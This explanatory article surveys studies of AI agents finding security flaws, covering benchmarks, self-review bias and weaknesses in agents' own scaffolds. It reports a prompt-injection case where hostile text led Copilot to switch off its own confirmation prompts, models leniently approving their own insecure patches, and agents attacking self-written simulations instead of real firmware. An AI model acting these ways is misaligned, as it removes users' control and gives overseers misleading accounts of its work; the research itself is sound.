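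The reviewing agent could read files, list folders and search file names, but it couldn't run the code. It wasn't told whether the code contained a flaw. A second model, the judge, compared the agent's findings with the original report and decided whether acting on them would have largely removed the problem.

| Model | Flaws found in 40 pull requests (95% interval) | Flaws found in 49 repository states (95% interval) |
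|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% (42–72%) | 67.3% (53–79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% (18–45%) | 69.4% (56–81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9–32%) | 44.9% (32–59%) |

The intervals are wide because there were so few cases. Sonnet found only one more flaw in repositories than GPT-5.5 did. After Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri corrected for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant.

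The scores in the table come from after a round of prompt tuning. GPT-5.5 reviewed the cases the agent had missed, including descriptions of the flaws, and proposed changes to the agent's instructions. The researchers then tested the agent on the same cases, so the new instructions may be overfitted, meaning they work better on those cases than they would on new ones. The effect was probably small, since no score moved by more than four cases and Sonnet's fell slightly on both tests.

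The repository test was also easier than it sounds. The agent could read the whole repository, but it started with a list of modified files to audit. If those were the files the fix later changed, the agent had much less to search. The instructions also included worked examples of flaws relevant to Airbnb.

The agents' logs help explain why scores were lower on pull requests. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 without opening any files. Most of these were small changes, such as a one-line parameter change or a new feature switch, but missing permission checks often get into code through such changes. On repositories, Opus was instructed to map the code first, and it then made nearly three times as many tool calls. Before any tuning, it found 36.7% of the flaws in repositories, compared with 17.5% in pull requests.

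Instructions to avoid false alarms probably lowered recall too. In its prompt for pull requests, Airbnb told the agent that it was better to miss a theoretical problem than to raise noise. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet each reported nothing on 74% of the pull requests where they missed the flaw. Sonnet often did so after a long search, averaging 25 tool calls per review. A programmer who tells an agent to report only what it is sure of should expect fewer false alarms but more missed flaws.

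Sometimes a model noticed the faulty code without recognising the danger. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 examined code that bypassed a permission check. Sonnet called it an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 concluded that a caller who had not logged in could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

GPT-5.5 also missed a known vulnerability in three cases. Each time, it read a file that loaded YAML, a common format for settings, in a notoriously unsafe way, and it reported nothing. This vulnerability has had a CVE number since 2022, so an early training cutoff can't explain the misses.

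All three models consistently missed errors in business rules and attacks that exhaust a server's resources. They also missed leaks of fields that only Airbnb's staff would know were sensitive, and cases where hostile input passed through several services before doing harm. They missed known flaws in outside libraries too, because they had no database to look up each library's version.

The judge, GPT-5.5, is another source of error. It graded its own reports as well as its competitors', and nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones at scale. Before tuning, it gave no verdict on 7 of Sonnet's 40 pull requests. Counting all seven as successes would have raised Sonnet's total from 13 to 20, close to GPT-5.5's 21.

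The study did not score false alarms. When Sonnet missed the known flaw in a repository, it still reported an average of five other problems. In one case, its eight findings covered five related parts of the service but not the part named in the original report. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think such findings could be genuine, in which case Sonnet finds more real flaws than its recall figure indicates. If most are false, a programmer would waste a lot of time checking them.

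### Searching a whole repository

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less to start from. Each agent received only the general description of a type of weakness, such as CWE-79, and had to name the files containing it. The paper tested 27 models on 500 vulnerabilities from 290 open-source repositories. The correct answer was the code files that the fix had changed, typically about three.

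The score is the F1 of the files named, averaged over all tasks. If the fix changed three files and the agent named two, one of them correctly, its precision would be 1/2, its recall 1/3 and its F1 0.4. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored best, at 0.229. It named exactly the right files in about 10% of trials and only wrong files in nearly half. In 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models named a single correct file.

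Scores fell as repositories grew. The average across all models was 0.598 in repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 in those larger than 10 megabytes.

The test is closer to a quick check than a thorough audit. Agents could only read the code and were limited to 15 commands, whereas a full scan by Cloudflare's harness can take hours. Running all 500 tasks with GPT-5.5 cost $141, or about 28 cents each. In about a third of all failures, the agent used up its commands without giving an answer. A longer search would probably find more vulnerabilities, but the test can't show how many more.

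Priyanshu and colleagues then gave the agents the repaired repositories with the same instructions. The correct answer was now to report nothing, which GPT-5.5 at its highest setting did in only 27.9% of cases. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, correctly reported nothing for 86.8% of the repaired copies, but it had also found almost nothing in the flawed ones (F1 of 0.024). Semgrep, the static analysis tool, correctly reported nothing for 91.2%, and its F1 on the flawed copies was 0.086, which is low but better than 14 of the 27 models.

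GPT-5.5 named at least one file in about 84% of trials on flawed copies. On repaired copies it did so in 72% at the highest setting and 81% at the default one. The mere fact that it reported something was therefore weak evidence that the flaw was present. Starting from an even chance, and using the more favourable 72%, a report would raise the probability only to

0.84 / (0.84 + 0.72) ≈ 54%.

Some of those reports on repaired copies may have been correct, because a repository can contain other undiscovered flaws of the same type. But the scoring also counted an agent that ran out of commands as having cleared the repaired copy, which raises the scores of indecisive models.

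VulnGym, the test by Ji and colleagues, gives agents more help but requires a more exact answer. It contains 184 advisories from 23 popular repositories, divided into 408 entries. Each entry is one complete route to a flaw, from where outside input enters to where the harm occurs. An advisory can have several entries because an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw in different ways. For example, if Open WebUI also let users import prompts from a file, that could be a second route to the same unsafe line.

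VulnGym therefore measures recall in two ways:

entry recall = entries found / all entries

advisory recall = advisories with at least one entry found / all advisories.

The hard cases, those with a route of nine or more steps, include 31 advisories and 46 entries. The OpenHands scaffold with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, finding 7 of the 31 advisories (22.58% advisory recall) and 7 of the 46 entries (15.22% entry recall). Neither it nor any of the other eight combinations of model and scaffold found a second route to the same flaw. Some of those flaws may have had only one route, but a programmer who relied on such an agent could block one route and leave another open.

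The agents received each advisory's title and description, which they wouldn't have in a real search. For Open WebUI, the title alone mentions both the prompts and the rich-text setting. A low score despite this help suggests that agents can struggle even when they know roughly what to look for.

The marking was strict, however. A finding counted only if the agent placed both ends of the route in the right files and within five lines of the right place. An agent that understood the flaw but pointed to the top of a long function would fail. In 103 of the 347 failures on hard cases, the agent named the right file for at least one end but missed the right lines for both. Many programmers would still have found such a report useful.

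The test also didn't include the strongest models. Ji and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 for the hard cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in ability it has found, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. VulnGym doesn't cover either model.

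Results also varied by scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7 advisories when running in OpenHands but only 3 in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 found 2 in OpenHands and 4 in Claude Code. With 31 cases, chance could explain much of the variation. A standard 95% interval for 7 of 31 is about 11% to 40%.

Ji and colleagues also tried giving agents part of the answer. When agents knew where the outside input came in, the best of them located 30.23% of the places where the harm occurred. When they instead knew where the harm occurred, the best located 18.60% of the entry points. Even with this help, no more than about 11% of the places any agent named were correct.

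### Reproducing a flaw that someone has described

Scores are much higher on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 flaws in open-source programs. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, cite 84.5% for Claude Code running GLM-5.3. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are second-hand, and published scores for closed models often come from the companies that sell them. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), for example, uses developers' own CyberGym scores for the closed models in its comparison.

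*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains how CyberGym tests agents. An agent typically gets a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the flawed version of the program but not the fixed one, which rules out inputs that crash it for unrelated reasons. The agent can submit trial inputs, see the results and try again before giving a final answer.

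Software can run the vulnerable and fixed versions and compare the results, so no judge model is needed. But the comparison fails if the original fix was incomplete, because a correct input crashes the "fixed" version as well. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports that CyberGym's creators found 18 such fixes and updated the affected versions.

Agents in both tests had a description of the flaw, so having one doesn't explain the gap between CyberGym's 84.5% and VulnGym's 22.58%. A more important difference is that a CyberGym agent sees how each trial input affected the program and can correct its mistakes, whereas VulnGym's agents could only read code. CyberGym also doesn't require agents to identify where the flaw is, so an agent can pass with an incomplete understanding of it.

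The flaws also differ. CyberGym's programs are written in C and C++, where memory errors often cause a crash that software can detect, whereas a missing permission check in a web application doesn't cause a crash. The 22.58% score is for VulnGym's hardest cases, while the 84.5% score is for all of CyberGym's tasks and comes from a newer model. The two scores don't contradict each other, and neither is an estimate of how many unknown flaws an agent would find in a programmer's code.

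| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Leading result described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function pairs (Lu and Lagaisse) | One function | Correct labels for both versions | 5.75% among language models |
| Airbnb pull requests (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri) | The change that introduced the flaw | A finding that would have led to a fix | 57.5% |
| File search (Priyanshu and colleagues) | A repository and a type of weakness | Naming the files that the fix changed | F1 of 0.229 |
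| VulnGym, hard cases (Ji and colleagues) | A repository and the advisory's description | Both ends of a route, within five lines | 22.58% |
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes only the flawed version | 84.5% |

CyberGym has a harder level that gives the agent only the source code, without a description of the vulnerability. This level is closer to an ordinary security review, but agents' high scores with the description are weak evidence of how they would do without it.

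The ready-made test environment also makes CyberGym easier. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to obtain firmware, the software built into devices, get it running themselves, and reproduce 30 CVEs in it. In 45.3% of the runs, the agent never ran the real firmware and instead attacked a simulation it had written. Such an attack may show that the agent understood the description, but not that the product is vulnerable, so a programmer who receives a working demonstration from an agent should check which program it ran against. GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, largely because it kept trying longer to get the firmware.

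### Results from newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest flagship model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI ran the test itself, without the safeguards that apply to the public product. The result suggests that Astra would be good at confirming a suspected flaw, but a model with that skill can still overlook flaws that nobody has pointed out.

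Tian and colleagues ran four agents on 40 real JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines of code. Claude Code found every known vulnerability in the original programs. This is the best detection result, far above the scores in the other repository tests, and being able to run code probably helped.

In their example of a successful search, OpenAI's Codex examined ua-parser-js, a library that identifies a visitor's browser and device from web request headers. Codex traced the device name from one header to a pattern-matching step that becomes extremely slow on certain long inputs. It found that the library limited the length of a similar header but not this one. Codex ran a hostile input and confirmed the slowdown before reporting the flaw.

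Claude Code may miss flaws in other software despite its perfect score on 40 applications. Tian and colleagues were studying how to hide vulnerabilities from agents, which requires vulnerabilities that agents can otherwise find, so they may have selected easier ones than average. Many production systems are also much larger than 37,000 lines, and Priyanshu and colleagues found that size made the search much harder.

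## Reviewing code the agent wrote itself

Most of those tests used code that people had written. An agent reviewing a comment page it built faces an extra difficulty, because whatever made it leave out the encoding step may also make it overlook the omission.

### Blind spots and leniency

A model may miss a vulnerability in its own code because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. If it never learned that putting a visitor's text into innerHTML is dangerous, it will write that line and then miss the problem in review, because writer and reviewer share the same blind spot. Or the model may have learned that the line is dangerous, and would flag it in someone else's code, but judge its own work leniently.

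Leniency might disappear if the model reviewed its code as if seeing it for the first time. A blind spot would remain, and another model, a tool or a person would have to supply the missing knowledge.

To tell them apart, a researcher can ask for three reviews of flawed code that a model wrote: one from that model in the same conversation, one from that model in a new conversation, and one from a different model.

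| Same conversation | New conversation | Different model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the flaw | Finds it | Finds it | Leniency |
| Misses the flaw | Misses it | Finds it | Blind spot |
| Misses the flaw | Misses it | Misses it | A flaw that is hard for models in general |

The experiment needs many flaws because answers vary between runs. It also needs code without flaws, to catch reviewers that flag everything. Nobody seems to have published the complete experiment for security flaws, but several studies have done parts of it.

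### Returning flaws to the models that wrote them

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had seven models write 500 programs each. The tasks were ordinary requests in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as memory allocation, passwords and database queries. A detection tool called COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs as vulnerable, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Because the tasks were all security-critical, these rates don't measure how often agents write flawed code in general.

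COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and passes candidates to Z3, a program that solves arithmetic and logical constraints. Blain and Noiseux count a flaw as proven if Z3 finds an input that triggers it. They had 1,055 proven findings, and the rest were only pattern matches.

One task asked for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. A typical answer contained this request for memory:

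`malloc(n * sizeof(int))`

The program asks for *n* times the size of one integer, which is normally 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result of 2³² or more wraps around past zero, like a car's mileage counter. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, then

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4,

which wraps around to 4. The program gets 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and then tries to store more than a billion integers there, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. To prevent this, the code must reject any *n* greater than the largest possible size divided by 4 before it multiplies. None of the seven models did so consistently.

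The proof depends on the 32-bit assumption. On most current computers, C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, and the same *n* would not cause a wrap-around. An attacker therefore can't always use a proven flaw on a particular machine. But Blain and Noiseux built test programs around seven selected flaws from the study, and six of the programs failed as predicted.

For the self-review test, Blain and Noiseux used an earlier, smaller set of 250 programs that five models had written for 50 tasks. Ninety of these had proven flaws. They asked each model to review its own flawed programs for security, and got 89 reviews because one request timed out. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18.

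Taken at face value, this suggests that the models usually had the knowledge but did not apply it when writing code. Another test on the same 50 tasks supports this. Blain and Noiseux told the models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, the wrap-around described above. The number of flagged programs fell only from 162 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%), and memory-allocation flaws hardly changed. Adding "write secure code" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to help much, at least with these models.

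However, the 78.7% is limited evidence that models can find their own flaws, because every program in the self-review test had a flaw and the paper reports no run on clean code. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%, so Mistral's perfect result could reflect skill or a tendency to call all code vulnerable. A model could also have called a program vulnerable for a reason other than the proven flaw.

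The models are also old: the Claude model in the self-review test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, and they conclude that this kind of formal verification should be mandatory. Their comparison with other tools favours COBALT because it includes only flaws that COBALT had been able to prove. Six established tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, caught 2 of those 90 flaws.

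### What clean code adds

An earlier study included sound programs as well as flawed ones. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each complete 324 programs and then judge their own work. They report that GPT-4o's recall was 63.14% on its own code and 99.58% on code by Codex, an older OpenAI model. The paper's other numbers suggest that something other than self-review explains this gap.

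Of the 531 Codex programs, 477 were vulnerable. GPT-4o detected 99.58% of these, but its recall and F1 together imply that it did so by flagging about 527 of the 531 programs, including nearly all the ones that weren't vulnerable.

The 63.14% is probably the share of sound programs that GPT-4o correctly cleared. According to the study's labels, GPT-4o wrote 88 vulnerable programs and 236 sound ones. No whole number out of 88 comes to 63.14%, but 149 out of 236 does. If so, because GPT-4o judged 217 of its 324 programs correctly overall, it caught 68 of the 88 vulnerable ones (77%) and raised false alarms on 87 of the 236 sound ones (37%).

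On this reading, GPT-4o's recall on its own code was close to the 78.7% in *Broken by Default*, but only 68 of its 155 alarms (44%) were correct. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested might have raised many false alarms too if they had been run on clean code. The GPT-4o numbers are rough, because Mou and colleagues used a language model to label the programs, and it agreed with human experts only about three-quarters of the time.

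### The same patch, presented differently

To detect leniency, researchers have to hold the code fixed and change how they present it to the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The title refers to a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

In the baseline condition, Khullar and colleagues opened a new conversation and put a patch in the user's message for the model to evaluate. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

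One experiment used bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a fix works. The models wrote patches and rated their correctness. The experiment then used the tests to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones.

They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half:

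AUROC = P(good rated higher) + ½ P(equal ratings).

A reviewer that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates good patches above bad ones has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline condition, where the patch appeared in a new conversation, to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, where it appeared as the reviewer's own work. Out of 100 pairs of a good and a bad patch, the reviewer would put about 1 in the wrong order in the baseline condition, 8 in the previous-turn condition and 11 in the same-turn condition.

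The drop in AUROC means that the model's ratings of its own bad patches rose more than those of its good ones, so a programmer can't correct for the bias just by demanding a higher score. If the model had added two points to its rating of every patch it wrote, the patches would have stayed in the same order and its AUROC would not have changed.

These AUROC figures appear to come from a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not from an average over all ten models. Khullar and colleagues found some bias in every model, but not on every task.

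In another test, on security, the researchers added comments to the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and steered the model towards insecure solutions, such as ones open to SQL injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. A fivefold increase could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many insecure patches the model approved.

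### Why position matters more than a label

Telling a model that it had written the patch did little to bias its ratings. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in the user's turn and attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Across these three conditions, a given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

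A plausible explanation is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. If the patch is in the model's earlier turn, the conversation already shows the assistant choosing that solution, so approving it is the consistent way to continue. A user's remark that "you wrote this" only adds a fact about the patch. Khullar and colleagues similarly describe the earlier reply as a commitment but leave the mechanism to future work.

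Position doesn't fully explain the bias, because models apparently also recognise their own output in some way. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the conditions that presented the patches as Sonnet's own. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch.

This makes self-review easy to overrate. Suppose a company tests whether its agent can approve its own changes by measuring how well the model separates good patches from bad ones in a fixed set. If other models or people wrote those patches, most of the bias would not show up in the test. The company might measure 0.99, choose an approval threshold that looks safe, and then get a score closer to 0.9 once the agent reviews its own patches.

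Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, while a coding agent may work for hours before it reviews anything. By then the scaffold may have replaced the original patch with a summary, and they did not test whether the bias persists when that happens. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

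### Reviewing in a new conversation

The simplest remedy is to put the finished code into a new conversation and ask for a review there. This costs more than a follow-up question because the provider can't reuse the computation it did for the original conversation. Adding "judge this as if someone else wrote it" to the original conversation is unlikely to work as well, since stating who wrote the code made little difference.

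No direct replication on 2026 models seems to have appeared. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of its own work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviews in the original conversation averaged an F1 of 27.1%, compared with 28.6% in a new conversation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

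This is only weak evidence against leniency. According to Song's logs, the model had planted the errors on instruction in separate sessions, so they weren't accidental mistakes it might defend. The reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request, so two things changed at once. Song could not check the records of Opus's reviews against the model's raw output and describes them as unverified.

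Song also tested a second review in the original conversation, as happens when a programmer types "check again". The average F1 fell to 21.7%, significantly lower than for a review in a new conversation.

A reviewer in a new conversation, though, loses whatever the earlier discussion established. If the user said that only administrators may delete comments and nobody tells the reviewer, it may not notice that the permission check is missing. A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the requirements but not the discussion of how the agent met them. It's unclear how much this helps. In Song's test, Opus did somewhat worse when a new session included the original request, although that difference wasn't significant either.

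### Adding a different model

Starting a new conversation doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, but a different model might have that knowledge. The three models in Echo's comparison, described earlier, mostly reported different issues in the same code, which gives some reason for optimism.

Song found that two separate reviews by Opus together caught 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85. The mixed pair would have caught about 96 if the two models had missed errors independently, but they tended to miss the same ones.

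GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer on this test. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair caught 82, and the difference was not significant. On the code samples alone, however, Opus in a new conversation had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% versus 37.2%). Using a weaker model just because it's different could make the review worse. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Opus reviewing in its original conversation.

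A different model can also make its own mistakes as a reviewer. About 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, according to an automated classification that Song did not check by hand. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool in the work did not exist.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and a draft solution but couldn't run the code. GPT-5.5's first drafts solved 71.6% of the problems. Reviewing its own drafts raised this to 84.5% (15 more problems), and having Opus review them raised it to 89.7% (21 more), so self-review achieved most of the gain that Opus's review did. Neither reviewer improved the results for Opus's own drafts.

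These results don't suggest that GPT-5.5 has a large blind spot, but they measure whether programs gave the right answers, not whether they were secure. Code can pass every functional test and still put a visitor's text into the page unencoded. The experiment also can't show whether Opus helped more because it was a different model or because it was better at these problems.

The most discouraging results come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), in which ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed their own and one another's code. Each model judged 1,090 wrong implementations, paired with correct implementations of the same requests. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The other three, including Astra, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

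To compare lenient and strict reviewers, the study uses Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of wrong code rejected − share of correct code rejected.

A reviewer that rejects everything, accepts everything or flips a coin scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. No model scored above 0.15. At scores this low, choosing a stricter model mostly trades missed errors for false alarms.

The wrong implementations rested on false assumptions and did not necessarily contain security flaws, so the numbers don't apply directly to vulnerabilities. The reviewers may also have lacked the information needed to spot the false assumptions. But the result suggests that the 0.99 in *Self-Attribution Bias* reflects a favourable case. Even a current model in a new conversation can judge code poorly if the information it has doesn't reveal the error.

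### Weaknesses that models share

A second model may miss some flaws because it has the same gap in knowledge as the first. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared automation scripts that three models wrote from identical prompts. Nine of the 17 types of vulnerability appeared in all three models' code. Claude Code reviewed the scripts and found vulnerabilities in every one, so some findings may be false alarms.

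*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using CodeQL, a static analysis tool, to detect vulnerabilities. Lists of the ten most common vulnerability types in the code of each of eight models contained only 11 types in total. Some overlap was inevitable because the tasks covered just 21 types, but the models clearly tended to make the same kinds of mistake.

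When models make the same mistakes in writing code, that is only indirect evidence that they overlook the same flaws in review. In *Broken by Default*, all seven models wrote unguarded memory requests, yet many of the self-reviews flagged programs with proven flaws.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a model writes safer code if it first lists five vulnerabilities that might arise in the task. They included that list in the prompt when the model wrote the code. Each task had a target weakness, the type of flaw that the task was likely to produce. Across 1,071 tasks, the share of GPT-4o's programs with the target weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6%, a far better result than the general security instructions in *Broken by Default* achieved.

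About 28 of GPT-4o's programs still had the target weakness, and roughly 25 of those came from the 306 tasks where none of the model's five hints named that weakness. Because the model writes these hints itself, they can't cover weaknesses it fails to identify.

The pattern reversed on another test, which had 321 tasks based on open-source code. About 28 programs again had the target weakness, but in roughly 20 of them GPT-4o had correctly named the weakness beforehand and still introduced it. Yan and colleagues found these tasks longer and more dependent on context. A correct warning was not enough, because the model also had to work out how to apply it.

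Wrong hints sometimes made the code less secure. On a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of target weaknesses rose from 12.4% to 22.3% when it used its own hints, and the increase came almost entirely from tasks where the hints had missed the target weakness. All eight models are old, and stronger ones probably write better hints. But a model that lists the risks before it starts is still reviewing itself, and it can list only the risks it thinks of.

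### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

Despite these problems, some researchers think people should stop inspecting most code changes. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than human reviewers. He thinks having agents write code while people check it is a dead end, because agents produce more code than people can read carefully, and reviewers end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

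Human inattention is a serious concern, since approval adds little protection if the person reviewing the comment page only glances at it. But the fact that human review can be poor doesn't show that agents' review is good enough. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and part of his case rests on agents' success at fixing reported bugs in SWE-bench, which is a different task from finding unreported flaws. On Airbnb's past pull requests, the best agent missed more than 40% of the known flaws. To compare agents with people, researchers would need to give both the same changes and count the flaws each misses.

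Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although repeated runs of the same model can find different flaws. He concedes that the writing and reviewing agents may have the same blind spots if they use the same family of models. For security, he recommends specialised reviewing models. To reduce missed defects in general, he suggests using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, all of which must approve a change before it is accepted. That would catch more flaws, but each added reviewer can also block sound code.

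His proposal depends on the reviewing agent being independent, but the reviewer often comes from the same product as the agent that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received at least one AI review. Only 45,269 (18%) had a review from a different product. The reviewer came from the same product in 95.7% of AI-reviewed pull requests written by GitHub Copilot, 76.5% of those by Devin and 54.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, but only 0.5% of those by Claude Code.

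Not all of this is strictly self-review, because a single product can run several models and its reviewer may start in a new conversation. The product's name alone doesn't settle this, so to know what protection the review adds, a programmer needs to find out which model reviewed the code and whether it saw the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

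## Finding weaknesses in the agent's own tools, settings and behaviour

Some of an agent's weaknesses are outside the code it writes. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes one in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). Hostile text in a bug report or code comment could lead Copilot to edit its own settings file and switch off its confirmation prompts, so that it then ran tools without asking the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval.

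The attack needed a model that followed text it should have treated as data, software that let the model edit its own settings, and a setting that removed the user's control. An agent would have to examine all three to find such a flaw in advance. Xu and colleagues suggest treating the agent as a system in its own right and adapting the methods agents use on other software. This works best for the scaffold's code, because settings are harder to judge and a model's response to hostile text isn't written down anywhere.

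### Searching the scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary software, and so are the tool servers that let an agent do things like search a database. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent with the source code can search it for vulnerabilities much as it would search Open WebUI's code.

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched five popular open-source agents for weaknesses: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Its system first maps an agent's components and the data that passes between them, using the agent's code. It then marks the agent's safeguards and possible weaknesses on the map. Some of these weaknesses come from public vulnerability databases, and others come from Claude Code, which scans the source code using ten sets of instructions.

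The system then looks for routes from outside input to a dangerous operation. For each route, it writes a hostile input, places it in a realistic conversation and runs the agent. In Aider, for example, one model plans changes and another edits the files, but the code that passes the plan between them switches off a check on it.

Lv and colleagues tested about 70 routes, and 44 of them (63%) led to a real security violation. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers so far. Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes.

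Running the agent seems to have helped. The system confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that checks agents' code and settings files for problems such as exposed passwords and overly broad permissions. Lv and colleagues report that this scanner produced no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, although they ran the comparison themselves.

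This is good evidence that agents can help find flaws in scaffolds, but Claude Code examined other products and had their source code. An agent may not have the source code for its own scaffold. Lv and colleagues also consider attacks by the agent's own user. These matter on a shared server, but a programmer alone on a laptop could run the same harmful command without the agent.

Flaws in scaffolds are common enough to be worth looking for. Maloyan and Namiot cite a research project called IDEsaster, which found more than 30 flaws in AI coding products, including Cursor, Copilot and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Some let attackers run commands or steal credentials. Vulnerability counts like this one don't show which product is safest.

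### Tools that agents build and adopt

Some agents add to their own scaffolds by writing tools for later use or adopting code from the internet. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested both practices in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

In the first test, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the model a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file designed to be written outside the chosen folder. On average, the models handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged all the results, including its own.

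In some cases the tool was flawed, while in others the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. A review of the code for ordinary flaws might have missed the problem, because the danger came from the new use.

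For the second test, Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects. The agent received each project as text and had to package it as a tool. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 27 (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused only one.

Shao and colleagues then told two of the models to assess each project's safety first and refuse anything unsafe. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models could apparently detect much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unless told to. Some of the increase may come from general caution, which could be tested by measuring how often the models refuse clean projects. Even with the instruction, Qwen3-235B accepted about 115 malicious samples.

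These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they couldn't run the code. Still, asking for a safety check before an agent adopts a tool takes almost no effort, and the check should happen before the tool has access to anything valuable.

### Permissions and connections

An agent that can read its settings file may still be unable to tell whether the settings are safe. Suppose the agent that built the comment page has a database password. It needs to know whether the password gives access to a test copy or the live site, whether it also works for the backups, and who else can write to the files the agent reads. The settings file may not include any of this information.

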